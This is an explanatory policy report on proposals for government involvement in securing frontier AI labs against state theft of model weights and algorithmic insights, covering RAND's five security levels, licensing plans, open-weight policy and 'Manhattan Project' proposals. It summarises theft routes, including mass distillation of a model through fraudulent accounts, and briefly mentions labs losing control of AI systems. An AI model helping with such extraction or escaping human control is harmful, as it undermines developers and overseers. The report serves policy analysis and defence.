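# Should Governments Secure Frontier AI Labs? Published Proposals and Positions, 2023 to 2026

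## What there is to steal, and what a government could do about it

A handful of private companies, most of them American, train the most capable AI models. They are known as frontier developers, or labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They hold files and know-how that a hostile state might send its intelligence service to steal, and few companies of any kind build their defences to stop that kind of theft. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers, companies, campaigners and legislators disagreed about who should protect the models, with proposals ranging from leaving it to the companies to having the state run AI development itself. Most of the argument took place in the United States.

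*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, sets out the basic disagreement over whether labs can be relied on to secure themselves. The labs have money, expertise and a commercial reason to guard their property, and several have published security commitments. But they are also competing, and a lab that thinks its rivals are skimping on security has a reason to skimp too. Nuclear power and electricity have long records as regulated industries, but AI has little precedent for one company's security lapse harming society at large, so the choice of policy depends heavily on how dangerous policymakers expect the models to become.

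### The weights

Training an AI model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. The weights are then stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file essentially has the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which gave the debate much of its vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief would also get the benefit of the data and research that went into training.

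Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. The thief still needs computers to run the model. He also needs its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which he may be able to work out from the weights themselves. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, he could generate about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 11 trillion words, for what it cost to train GPT-4.

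The owner also cannot supervise a stolen copy, and nobody can recall it. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, noted that when developers publish weights on purpose, people who hold them can run the model on their own machines, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

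Frontier weights run to terabytes, and their size gives the defender an advantage. If a lab capped the flow of data out of its servers at one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to leave. A lab can also store the weights in a few places and let staff use them only through software that never gives them a copy.

### The know-how

None of this works for algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a better architecture or way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make it cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights together halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months.

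A stolen insight, such as a training method, can improve every later model the thief builds, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Stolen weights work at once, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had obtained the method before publication would have gained no usable model, but he could have improved any language model he was able to train.

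They also point to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that came close to leading US models on several benchmarks, reportedly with a tenth or less of the computing power and budget. The example illustrates the value of good methods rather than theft, and the cost comparison is shaky. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, while analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

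Insights are harder to protect than weights because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and because the best ones can be very short. Participants in the workshop behind the study thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture under today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, compared with RAND's 38 for weights. The additions include questioning former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 specialists who took part ranked human spying as the highest-priority threat. Their ranking is informed opinion rather than a count of incidents, but it makes sense given that people carry insights in their heads and talk about them.

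Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the second picks up abilities of the first without access to its weights. Lawfare reported in 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Chinese labs had collected 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In 2024, RAND included distillation in its list of 38 attacks on model weights, but securing the weights doesn't prevent it, because the attacker collects the outputs by using the model as a customer.

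### Five levels of security, five kinds of attacker

A claim that a lab is secure needs to specify which attackers it is secure against. In 2024, RAND defined five classes of attacker by how much they can spend on a single operation, and five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to hold off the class with the same number.

| Level | Attack it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
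| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable hacker | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100, from hackers to agent-runners | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

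Insiders are the exception in the third row. They have far less money than a syndicate, but they already have a badge.

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers or most of their operations, but that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of their operations. RAND built the scale from the literature and from interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

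A lab that has properly reached SL3 keeps its weights on dedicated machines under central control. Staff reach them through a narrow software interface, sensitive actions need a second person's approval, and both people and software watch for odd behaviour. An intruder has to get through two independent layers of security to reach the weights. Such a lab can be expected to stop a disgruntled researcher with legitimate access from stealing the model, because the interface won't give him the weights and a colleague has to approve anything unusual. It can also be expected to stop a criminal gang that tricks an employee and takes over her laptop, because the laptop holds no weights and the gang would still have to get past the lab's other defences.

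A state service might instead assign a hundred people to the operation for a year. They would exploit flaws in common software that its makers don't know about (zero-days), tamper with a supplier's product, and look for an engineer with debts to recruit. SL3 isn't meant to stop an attack like this, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred operations of this size a year. SL4 is meant to stop them. It has four independent layers of security, and at critical points it relies on hardware instead of software to limit how fast data can leave.

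SL5 assumes a thousand people and a billion dollars, a thousand times the gang's budget. It adds these measures to everything below it:

- Except when the model is in production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world.
- The lab supervises everyone who comes near them and protects them to the standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive secrets.
- Software and hardware come from inside the lab or from an extremely reliable source.
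- There are eight independent layers, and when security conflicts with keeping the service running, security wins.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. A later RAND report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, argues that builders could now use proven technology to make very secure centres for running finished models. These centres would need fixed software and limited connections, which rules out most ordinary commercial use.

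Anthropic wrote in its report on its ASL-3 protections that the security measures were meant to protect weights against non-state attackers. They include limits on outgoing data and two-party authorisation. The stated aim roughly matches SL3 and does not include the state services in the last two rows.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to insights. Their highest level includes government-style clearance for staff, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

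### What a state could do

Governments can get involved in securing AI labs in several ways, listed here from least to most intrusive. The order is approximate, since some labs might prefer a research grant to a team of government hackers in their network.

1. Sharing threat intelligence. The state tells labs what it knows about the people attacking them. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, did so publicly, together with the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA, in an advisory on distillation. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named six Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba among them. Labs can act on such a warning or ignore it.
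2. Writing standards. A public body drafts security rules that labs may adopt. There is a gap to fill: Mitch and colleagues cite a review in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on six different sources for their security practices.
3. Testing and vetting services. Government hackers attack a lab's systems at its invitation and report the holes, and government screeners check its staff in ways that a private employer can't.
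4. Funding research. Some of what SL5 requires did not exist in 2024, such as tamper-resistant hardware specialised for AI. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to get there; he was the lead author of RAND's 2024 study.
5. Conditions on government contracts. Agencies buy only from labs that meet a set standard. Mitch and colleagues sketch this as an extension of FedRAMP, the scheme under which the US government approves cloud services. A lab that dislikes the terms can decline the business.
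6. Legal mandates. A statute obliges developers of high-risk models to meet security standards whether or not they sell to the government. In the version that Mitch and colleagues sketch, a new institute in the Commerce Department would sort developers by risk, inspect them, run its own break-in tests, and fine or suspend those who fail.
7. A government-run project. The state directs the development of the most advanced AI in facilities that it secures, an idea that usually goes by the name of a "Manhattan Project" for AI. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* links SL5 to this scenario: Nevo told its author that such a project would need SL5 against a highly capable rival with an AI programme of its own, like China.

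The camps differ in how much government involvement they support. The laissez-faire camp wants firms and markets to settle lab security. It can accept warnings, voluntary standards and industry-run certification, but no new duties. The partnership camp wants government to offer intelligence, standards, testing and money to firms that take part by choice, but not to impose requirements. The mandate camp would add legal requirements. A smaller group wants a government-run project.

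Contract conditions are voluntary in form, but Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* argues that procurement requirements would have "an effect similar to broad market regulation" because US cloud companies supply the infrastructure for many labs. That effect could appeal to supporters of partnership and worry opponents of mandates.

In the same 2023 post, Anthropic supported partnership for the present and left open a mandate later. It called for public-private cooperation like that in critical infrastructure, and said that many measures could begin as voluntary arrangements but that it might in time be appropriate to use procurement or regulatory powers to compel them. By June 2026 Anthropic (2026) was recommending definitions for a legal framework, and the first item on its list of "critical safety incidents" is the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights.

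The answer can also depend on what is being protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. A legislator could split the question in the same way. An inspector can check how a lab stores its weights. A law about researchers' conversations and holidays is a much bigger demand, and someone who supports binding rules for weights may well not want it.

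### Main documents, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Anthropic publishes *Frontier Model Security*.
- 2023: RAND publishes its interim report on securing model weights.
- 30 May 2024: RAND announces the final report, with the SL1 to SL5 scale.
- July 2024: NTIA reports on models whose developers release the weights openly.
- February and March 2025: the White House takes public comments for its AI strategy (the 2025 consultation).
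- 23 July 2025: the Trump administration publishes that strategy, the AI Action Plan.
- 2025: RAND publishes *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, and gives it that title in October.
- April 2026: the White House issues a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling US models on an industrial scale; NewKerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports a plan to share intelligence with US companies.
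- May 2026: the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appears.
- June 2026: Anthropic publishes its *Advanced AI Framework*.
- 20 July 2026: RAND publishes *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.
- 8 September 2026: the NSA, CISA and the FBI issue their joint advisory on distillation.

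## What the first research reports asked of governments, 2023 and 2024

Writers on lab security in 2023 and 2024 mostly agreed that labs needed much stronger protection, but they disagreed about the government's role. RAND recommended extensive measures for labs and almost none for government, while a four-person firm working for the State Department proposed a licensing agency backed by criminal law.

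Theft was an early concern. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his April testimony to a Senate subcommittee, RAND president Jason Matheny (2023) described his fear of AI that helps people make cyber weapons and bioweapons that nobody can reliably defend against. He thought that whoever had such a model would most likely have stolen it from the United States or built it with American technology and chips. In 2023 people mostly talked about catastrophe, and competition with China became the main argument later.

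### Advice to the labs

Matheny was also one of five co-authors on RAND's interim report on securing model weights, which came out later that year. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, the team had found about 40 ways to steal weights. The final study, published in May, lists 38 (RAND, 2024). The team normally included an attack only if it found evidence that somebody had carried it out. It made exceptions when most of the experts who commented thought a new method was likely to work, or when several experts vouched for secret cases. The list ranges from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins and military takeover.

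Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study. The team interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at frontier labs, four who had worked at one before, and six information security specialists in the government's national security agencies. More than half of the interviewees had a lab background, but RAND still wrote that labs had not yet fully put in place eight measures it considered urgent. It thought labs could manage most of them within about a year.

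RAND wanted each lab to do the following:

- Write a security plan built around theft of the weights.
- Keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems.
- Let fewer people reach them.
- Harden the software through which those people work with the weights.
- Run a programme against insider threats.
- Build several layers of defence, in case one fails.
- Hire outsiders to attack the lab the way real adversaries would.
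- Adopt confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on it.

RAND thought the last one was harder than the others, though industry strongly supported it. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

OpenAI had already written in October 2023, as VentureBeat reported, that it didn't distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft. That statement covers deliberate sharing but not how many employees could copy the weights.

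All eight measures are for labs to carry out. RAND wrote that governments could help too, but that their efforts were "beyond the scope of this report". It also warned against treating its Security Levels as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it did not decide which models needed which level.

The RAND report explained why government might take an interest. A company can reasonably decide for itself which attackers to worry about if bad security only costs it money, but if the stolen model could hurt other people, one security team's unusual view of the threat affects everyone. RAND wanted officials and labs to have a shared vocabulary for discussing this, "whether through regulation or voluntary commitments", and didn't choose between the two.

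### Why RAND thought SL5 needed the state

RAND mentioned government help only once, when it said that reaching SL5 would probably require assistance from the national security community. It did not specify what that assistance would be, but its study includes several reasons why a company would struggle to reach SL5 alone.

Commercial models have to answer customers over the internet, which makes SL5 difficult to reach. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL5 would also require new AI hardware. RAND suggested a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key on its owner's behalf without revealing it. The new device would hold the model's weights and answer questions without releasing the weights.

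Companies also can't see most of the attacks they need to prepare for. Many of the national security experts who talked to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So a lab that plans its defences from published incidents will underestimate the attackers, and the people who could correct that estimate mostly work for governments. Testing has a similar problem, because even at SL4, RAND wanted labs to bring in testers who had dealt with intelligence agencies, and people usually get that experience by working for one.

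Private firms also lack some of the powers that SL5 seems to require. A company can't grant its staff government security clearances or fight off a military takeover.

RAND estimated that it might take around five years to develop and deploy the defences needed against the strongest states, and it was unsure whether anyone would do so "without proactive solicitation". It didn't say who would have to ask for them. Government is the obvious candidate, since people who pay for a chatbot are unlikely to demand eight independent layers of security. RAND recommended starting early on the slow parts, such as isolated networks and physical limits on how much data can leave.

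Sella Nevo has since called for a national effort to reach SL5, and he and his co-author Henry Bradley worked on the 2026 study of algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Dan Lahav, a co-author of both the 2023 and 2024 reports, now runs the security firm Irregular, so he has a commercial interest in labs taking security seriously. In 2025 a different team at RAND took up the question that the 2024 study had set aside and compared four arrangements, from government-enforced standards to self-regulation with government help.

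### Buying power and partnership

Anthropic had published its own proposals in July 2023, between Matheny's testimony and the interim report. Its post on frontier model security is a statement of company policy and isn't based on interviews or data. Anthropic thought that advanced AI could upend nations' economic and security affairs, and that labs therefore had to protect models and research far better than companies protect other commercial technology.

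Anthropic's main request to other labs was two-party control, under which no employee has standing access to the systems where a lab trains, stores and runs its models. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted every lab to do this and argued that small ones could afford it. It also wanted labs to follow two existing standards for secure software development, so that anyone checking a model in use could trace it to its developer.

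It proposed that the standards agency NIST extend its secure software rules to cover AI model development, and that federal buyers require AI and cloud companies to follow those rules and use two-party control as a condition of government contracts. It also proposed that government treat AI labs somewhat like banks and other critical infrastructure, perhaps as a special part of the IT sector, so that labs and agencies could share information about attackers.

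As a precedent for its second request, Anthropic cited a 2021 executive order that directed the White House budget office to write purchasing rules on software security. Anthropic said the industry then invested heavily to keep its federal contracts, but gave no figures. Anthropic was already adopting the measures it recommended, so the rules would have cost it less than they would have cost a rival starting from nothing. This is relevant when weighing its proposal, though it doesn't make the rules bad.

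The third request, to treat labs like banks and other critical infrastructure, has a bigger problem. RAND concluded that the requirements and resources in those sectors don't reliably keep foreign states out, citing the US intelligence community's 2023 threat assessment, which lists several foreign agencies able to penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. Treating labs the same way might make them safer than they were in 2023, but it wouldn't get them to SL5.

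Anthropic kept to this position in *Security controls including securing model weights*, a statement for the UK government that again offered to recommend regulatory approaches that encourage good security. Its own practice had also caught up by May 2025, when it listed two-party authorisation among the protections it was using. It made its proposals for a legal framework in June 2026.

### Legal duties and licences

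Other writers wanted the government to start by finding out who could train dangerous models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the White House science office in July 2023 that a dangerous model is hard to stop from spreading once somebody has developed or released it (CNAS 2023). It wanted the federal government to set thresholds for what counts as a frontier model, and to track data centres and work with their operators to establish where each such model came from. CNAS listed strong cybersecurity among the things labs should do, and asked the government for substantial research funding through bodies such as the National Science Foundation.

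In written testimony to the Senate's homeland security committee, Jeff Alstott, a co-author of both RAND reports, proposed six federal actions against the threats from advanced AI. The first was a legal duty for owners of very large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, to report the clusters to the government, check the identity of anyone doing a very large training run, and maintain "adequate cybersecurity".

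Alstott, who worked on the RAND study, asked Congress to require security by law, although the study set government action aside. A technical study and a request to Congress have different purposes, so the study's omission of regulation in 2024 is poor evidence that the people who wrote it opposed regulation. The duty Alstott proposed would fall on whoever runs the cluster, which may be a cloud company rather than the lab, and somebody would still have to decide what "adequate" means.

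The most ambitious plan came from Gladstone AI, which ran technical briefings on AI for government employees and was founded by the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris. The State Department commissioned the plan in November 2022, under a contract that TIME put at $250,000. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) compared the risks from advanced AI to those from weapons of mass destruction. They argued that competition pushes labs to spend on capabilities at the expense of safety and security. A foreign power could then steal a model and use it against the United States, or a lab could lose control of a system it had built. They thought the spread of the technology made both dangers worse.

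Under their plan, the President's agencies would spend the first one to three years imposing interim mandatory safeguards on advanced AI developers, with a task force to oversee them and an observatory to track the field. The agencies would also control the supply chain for advanced AI, including through export controls. Over the longer term, four years or more, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and license AI development and deployment. Congress would also establish criminal and civil liability, and could define emergency powers for incidents that move too fast for ordinary procedure. An international agency would follow, to verify that countries were complying.

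Harris and colleagues measured safety in "breakout" time, meaning how long someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. Their example rules would keep anyone at least 18 months away from a GPT-4 equivalent, even on worst-case assumptions. Someone who steals the finished weights needs no training time, so a licensing scheme built around breakout time depends on labs keeping their weights safe, however well it controls chips and training runs.

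One report, according to TIME, said that authorities should urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Such a ban could make it illegal for a lab to release the weights of its own model.

Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months on the plan and talked to more than 200 people, including officials from three countries, cloud providers, security experts and contacts at the labs. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes the interviews as being about what risks keep these people up at night. Such interviews are a good way to collect worries but a poor way to find out how likely the risks are. For the claim that someone could steal models from badly secured labs, Harris and colleagues cite their own earlier survey. They acknowledged that some of their recommendations might be flawed and that excessive regulation could harm innovation.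 A notice on the cover says the views are theirs and not the State Department's, so it would be wrong to call this the department's plan.

Readers also took some of the numbers too literally. In a reply to a long review, *On the Gladstone Report*, a co-author explained that the numerical licensing thresholds were only examples of how a regulator might calculate them, because the field was changing too quickly for fixed ones. Gladstone AI (2024) still supported licensing. Its June 2024 guide for Congress, drawn from the 280-page plan, called on legislators to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. The same month, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* brought the idea of a government-run project to a wide audience.

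The proposals would have had different consequences for a lab that let hundreds of employees copy its model weights. In 2024, RAND would have advised the lab to stop. Under Anthropic's proposed purchasing rules, it would have risked losing federal contracts but could have kept selling to other customers. Under Gladstone's proposed licensing scheme, it could have lost its licence to train its next model if the new agency had made weight security a licence condition.

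### Models that developers give away

RAND observed in 2024 that there is little point in guarding a model that its developer has published. A law against careless storage therefore achieves little if the lab can put the same file on the internet. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to look into open weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, took public comments and reported in July 2024.

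NTIA's *Policy Approaches* considered whether government should restrict the release of model weights, watch the risks and build up its ability to respond, or accept openness and perhaps even subsidise it.

Restrictions might make it harder for hostile states to build on American models and for criminals to adapt them. They would also hinder research, including safety research, and could drive talent and investment to more permissive countries. If other countries with capable developers didn't adopt similar restrictions, the risks would remain. Leaving everything to the market would burden companies least but would limit the government's ability to understand new risks.

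NTIA chose the middle option, monitoring, and acknowledged its drawbacks. Monitoring takes staff and money, and it could force companies to hand over proprietary information, which NTIA thought would need careful handling. A government office that holds the secrets of several labs is also an attractive target.

In its *Recommendations*, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, or to conclude that restrictions would never be justified. It asked government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act once the added risk of open weights substantially outweighed the benefit. That action could include requiring a licence before release, under existing export law or a new act of Congress. NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet do this monitoring properly.

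NTIA wanted government to encourage audits of certain closed models, particularly those more capable than the best open ones, and to require such audits where it had the authority. Closed models show what open models will probably be able to do later, and NTIA called the delay between them the "policymaking runway", the time officials have to prepare. If someone steals a closed model and publishes it, officials lose that time. Yet NTIA's recommendations contain little about theft and no duty on labs to protect the weights they keep private.

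Like Gladstone, the agency had trouble with numerical thresholds. Biden's order defined the models of concern partly as those with at least tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, fell outside the definition but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. Any law that singles out "frontier" models by size, including a security law, would have to account for small models that outperform larger ones.

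A year later, in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration encouraged open-weight models and wanted the leading ones to be American.

| Document | Government action asked for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2023 | NIST rules for model development, purchasing conditions, partnership as in critical infrastructure | Voluntary at first, then contract terms, perhaps mandates later |
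| CNAS, July 2023 | Thresholds for frontier models, tracking of data centres, research funding | Government works with data centre operators |
| Alstott, Senate testimony | Reporting, cybersecurity and customer checks for very large computing clusters | Legal duty |
| Harris and colleagues, February 2024 | Interim safeguards, then a licensing agency | Licences, with civil and criminal liability |
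| RAND, May 2024 | None, apart from probable national security help with SL5 | None |
| NTIA, July 2024 | Monitoring, with no limits on open weights for the time being | Audits where the law allows, licensing held in reserve |

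## The case for a government-run project

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) made the best-known argument for state-directed AI development in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series. OpenAI, where he was a researcher, had fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated that as a leak. Alongside the series, he launched an investment fund that bets on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work as well as people can. He therefore gains if investors believe AGI is close, though a state takeover of the labs might not suit their shareholders.

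Most of the case for a state project is in two chapters, *Lock Down the Labs* and *The Project*. It runs roughly like this:

1. AGI could arrive by 2027, and the superintelligence that follows (AI much smarter than people) will be "an utterly decisive military technology".
2. The labs are already losing their secrets. Within 12 to 24 months, "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.
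3. Once China makes theft its top priority, it is "probably impossible for a private company to get good enough security".
4. Only government has the vetting powers, the secure facilities and the knowledge of how spies work.
5. So the state will step in, and it should: "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project".

### Evidence and forecast

The date for AGI is a forecast, and so is the jump to superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner expects because AI systems would take over AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The objection looks somewhat weaker two years later. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard on his personal blog, judged that by 21 May 2026 most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he examined had come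 true, gained support or were on track, though AGI itself wasn't due until 2027.

There is evidence that labs were easy to steal from. *Lock Down the Labs* describes the US indictment of a Google engineer who copied AI source code into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Google probably had the best security of any AI developer, and Aschenbrenner says it caught the man only because of other careless acts, such as immediately founding prominent start-ups in China. Google DeepMind had also rated its own protection of model weights at level 0 on a scale that runs to 4. Aschenbrenner put the defence needed against North Korea at level 3.

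The chapter also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research. The claim that key breakthroughs would leak within two years is a forecast, but a reasonable one if, as Aschenbrenner says, thousands of people across the labs knew the most important secrets and the labs did almost no background checks.

Aschenbrenner supports the claim that a company can't resist a determined state by listing past intelligence operations, such as one that got into an air-gapped nuclear weapons programme. He also cites an unnamed security expert, who estimated that China would probably still get the weights after a private crash programme on security if it made them its top priority, and that only something like a government project could lower the odds of theft below ten percent. The estimate fits RAND's 2024 view that reaching SL5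 would probably require help from the national security community, but it is still one person's guess.

Aschenbrenner thinks some private firms can keep secrets. He points to quantitative trading firms, which protect their advantage even though a competitor could learn it in an hour's conversation. He thought labs could resist ordinary economic espionage by copying these firms, but not an all-out Chinese effort, which he didn't think had started as of 2024. So the security case for a state project depends on China escalating and on the labs being unable to keep up even with outside help.

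Spies have stolen 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's record isn't perfect, but argues that nobody else has the necessary legal powers. Government can vet staff intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking, and guard a data centre like a military base. These are good reasons to involve government in security, but it wouldn't have to direct the research to use these powers. It could vet a private lab's staff and guard its buildings while the lab continued to choose what to train.

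In *The Project*, he makes a separate argument for state direction, that a company chief should no more command superintelligence than a nuclear arsenal. He doesn't expect lab researchers to become soldiers or civil servants. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture in which labs and cloud companies merge more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the dangerous early period, companies would be free to build civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology to build the 707.

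### A race to AGI, with security left out

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members voted for. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on China. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, an issue of the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, called the Commission well respected in Washington and said the recommendation immediately drew the attention of AI policy researchers.

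The Commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also asked that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the government's highest priority for industrial goods. These measures would speed up the work but would not stop anyone from stealing the results.

This omission is strange for a body whose job is to worry about China. The Commission's report described the United States and China as "neck and neck" across critical technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, and Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, summed up the goal as being first to AGI. If Aschenbrenner is right about how easily secrets leak, a programme that paid labs to go faster without securing them would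 speed up China as well. The two proposals are very different, although both are called a Manhattan Project.

### Gladstone's plan to secure first

Gladstone AI, the small firm behind the 2024 licensing plan for the State Department, took nearly the opposite view. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and lab staff. They left open whether there should be a national project, and asked what one would have to get right. They proposed slowing China down, securing American labs, and only then pushing towards superintelligence. They argued that the United States has no lead until its labs are secure.

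*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, covers physical security in much more detail than Aschenbrenner does. In November 2024 the Harrises toured a data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead guessed that repairs would take six months to a year. The facility was worth about $2 billion, and the Harrises say a few hundred thousand dollars would fix the weakness.

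Other problems would take longer to fix. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that supervise a server even when it is switched off. An attacker who controlled them would have privileged access to the server. Chinese firms make many of the transformers and other parts that data centres need. One security expert told Harris and Harris that labs would need at least 18 months to two years to reach SL4, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Several teams studying whether existing data centres could be upgraded had provisionally concluded that they couldn't.

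They also report serious security lapses at the labs. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights undetected. He said OpenAI left both open for months. Harris and Harris concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, and that Americans should assume it knows all of the labs' algorithmic secrets.

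Readers can't check much of this, because the brothers understandably blacked out many of the attack methods and most of their witnesses are anonymous. The former employees who complain about security may also be unrepresentative. The data centre tour is better evidence than the claim of total penetration, because the site's own security lead agreed about how long repairs would take.

Harris and Harris propose a project that would be less government-run than its name suggests. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they spoke to, including some in government, doubted that the state could manage frontier AI day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore have government, probably through the Department of Energy, supervise the project at a high level and closely monitor its security, its chain of command and whether the AI stays under human control. Companies would do the research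 and investors would keep paying for it, since the biggest cloud companies' planned spending for 2025 was already equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. Government would pay for the security and oversight that investors have little reason to fund.

The plan still gives speed high priority. Harris and Harris would exempt project sites from environmental rules and power them with large gas turbines. They warn that security rules that cripple American researchers would be as bad as leaks, and they want the government to help pay for tools that make secure work less annoying.

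### Would rivals stand by?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes China would accept permanent inferiority it could act to prevent. If superintelligence is as decisive as its advocates believe, a rival has strong reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking a training run or, in the extreme case, attacking the data centre. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They didn't object to securing labs, and they wanted to keep model weights from terrorists and rogue states.

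Harris and Harris agree that a government project would risk sabotage. Everyone they consulted thought a superintelligence cluster would use too much energy to hide. But Harris and Harris argue that a private lab close to superintelligence would face the same attacks with less protection. Some of their interviewees, including former NSA officers, thought the most likely outcome on the current course was that China would steal a leading lab's model, wreck its data centre and finish the work itself.

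This reply works for a project that only defends itself, but the proposal also calls for offensive operations against Chinese AI efforts from the first day, on the grounds that nobody can build a perfect defence. A rival that tolerates a company it can spy on might still feel forced to attack a government programme that is attacking it. The proposal treats the risk of escalation as acceptable and smaller than the risk of waiting, but gives no way to measure either.

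Sabotage also makes theft harder to prevent. If an attacker disables the highly secure data centre where a lab is training its model, the lab can either stop work or move the model to a weaker site where spies can reach it. A lab in a race will be tempted to move. Harris and Harris credit Hendrycks with pointing out that if neither country is racing, a damaged lab can keep its weights locked up and wait for repairs. Racing therefore makes weights harder to protect, however much the project spends on security.

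In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence confers a decisive advantage and governments know it, racing raises the chance of war between great powers. It also leaves less time to ensure that anyone can control the system, and it threatens democracy in the country that wins. They see this as a problem of trust, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced if it could be confident that the others were holding back.

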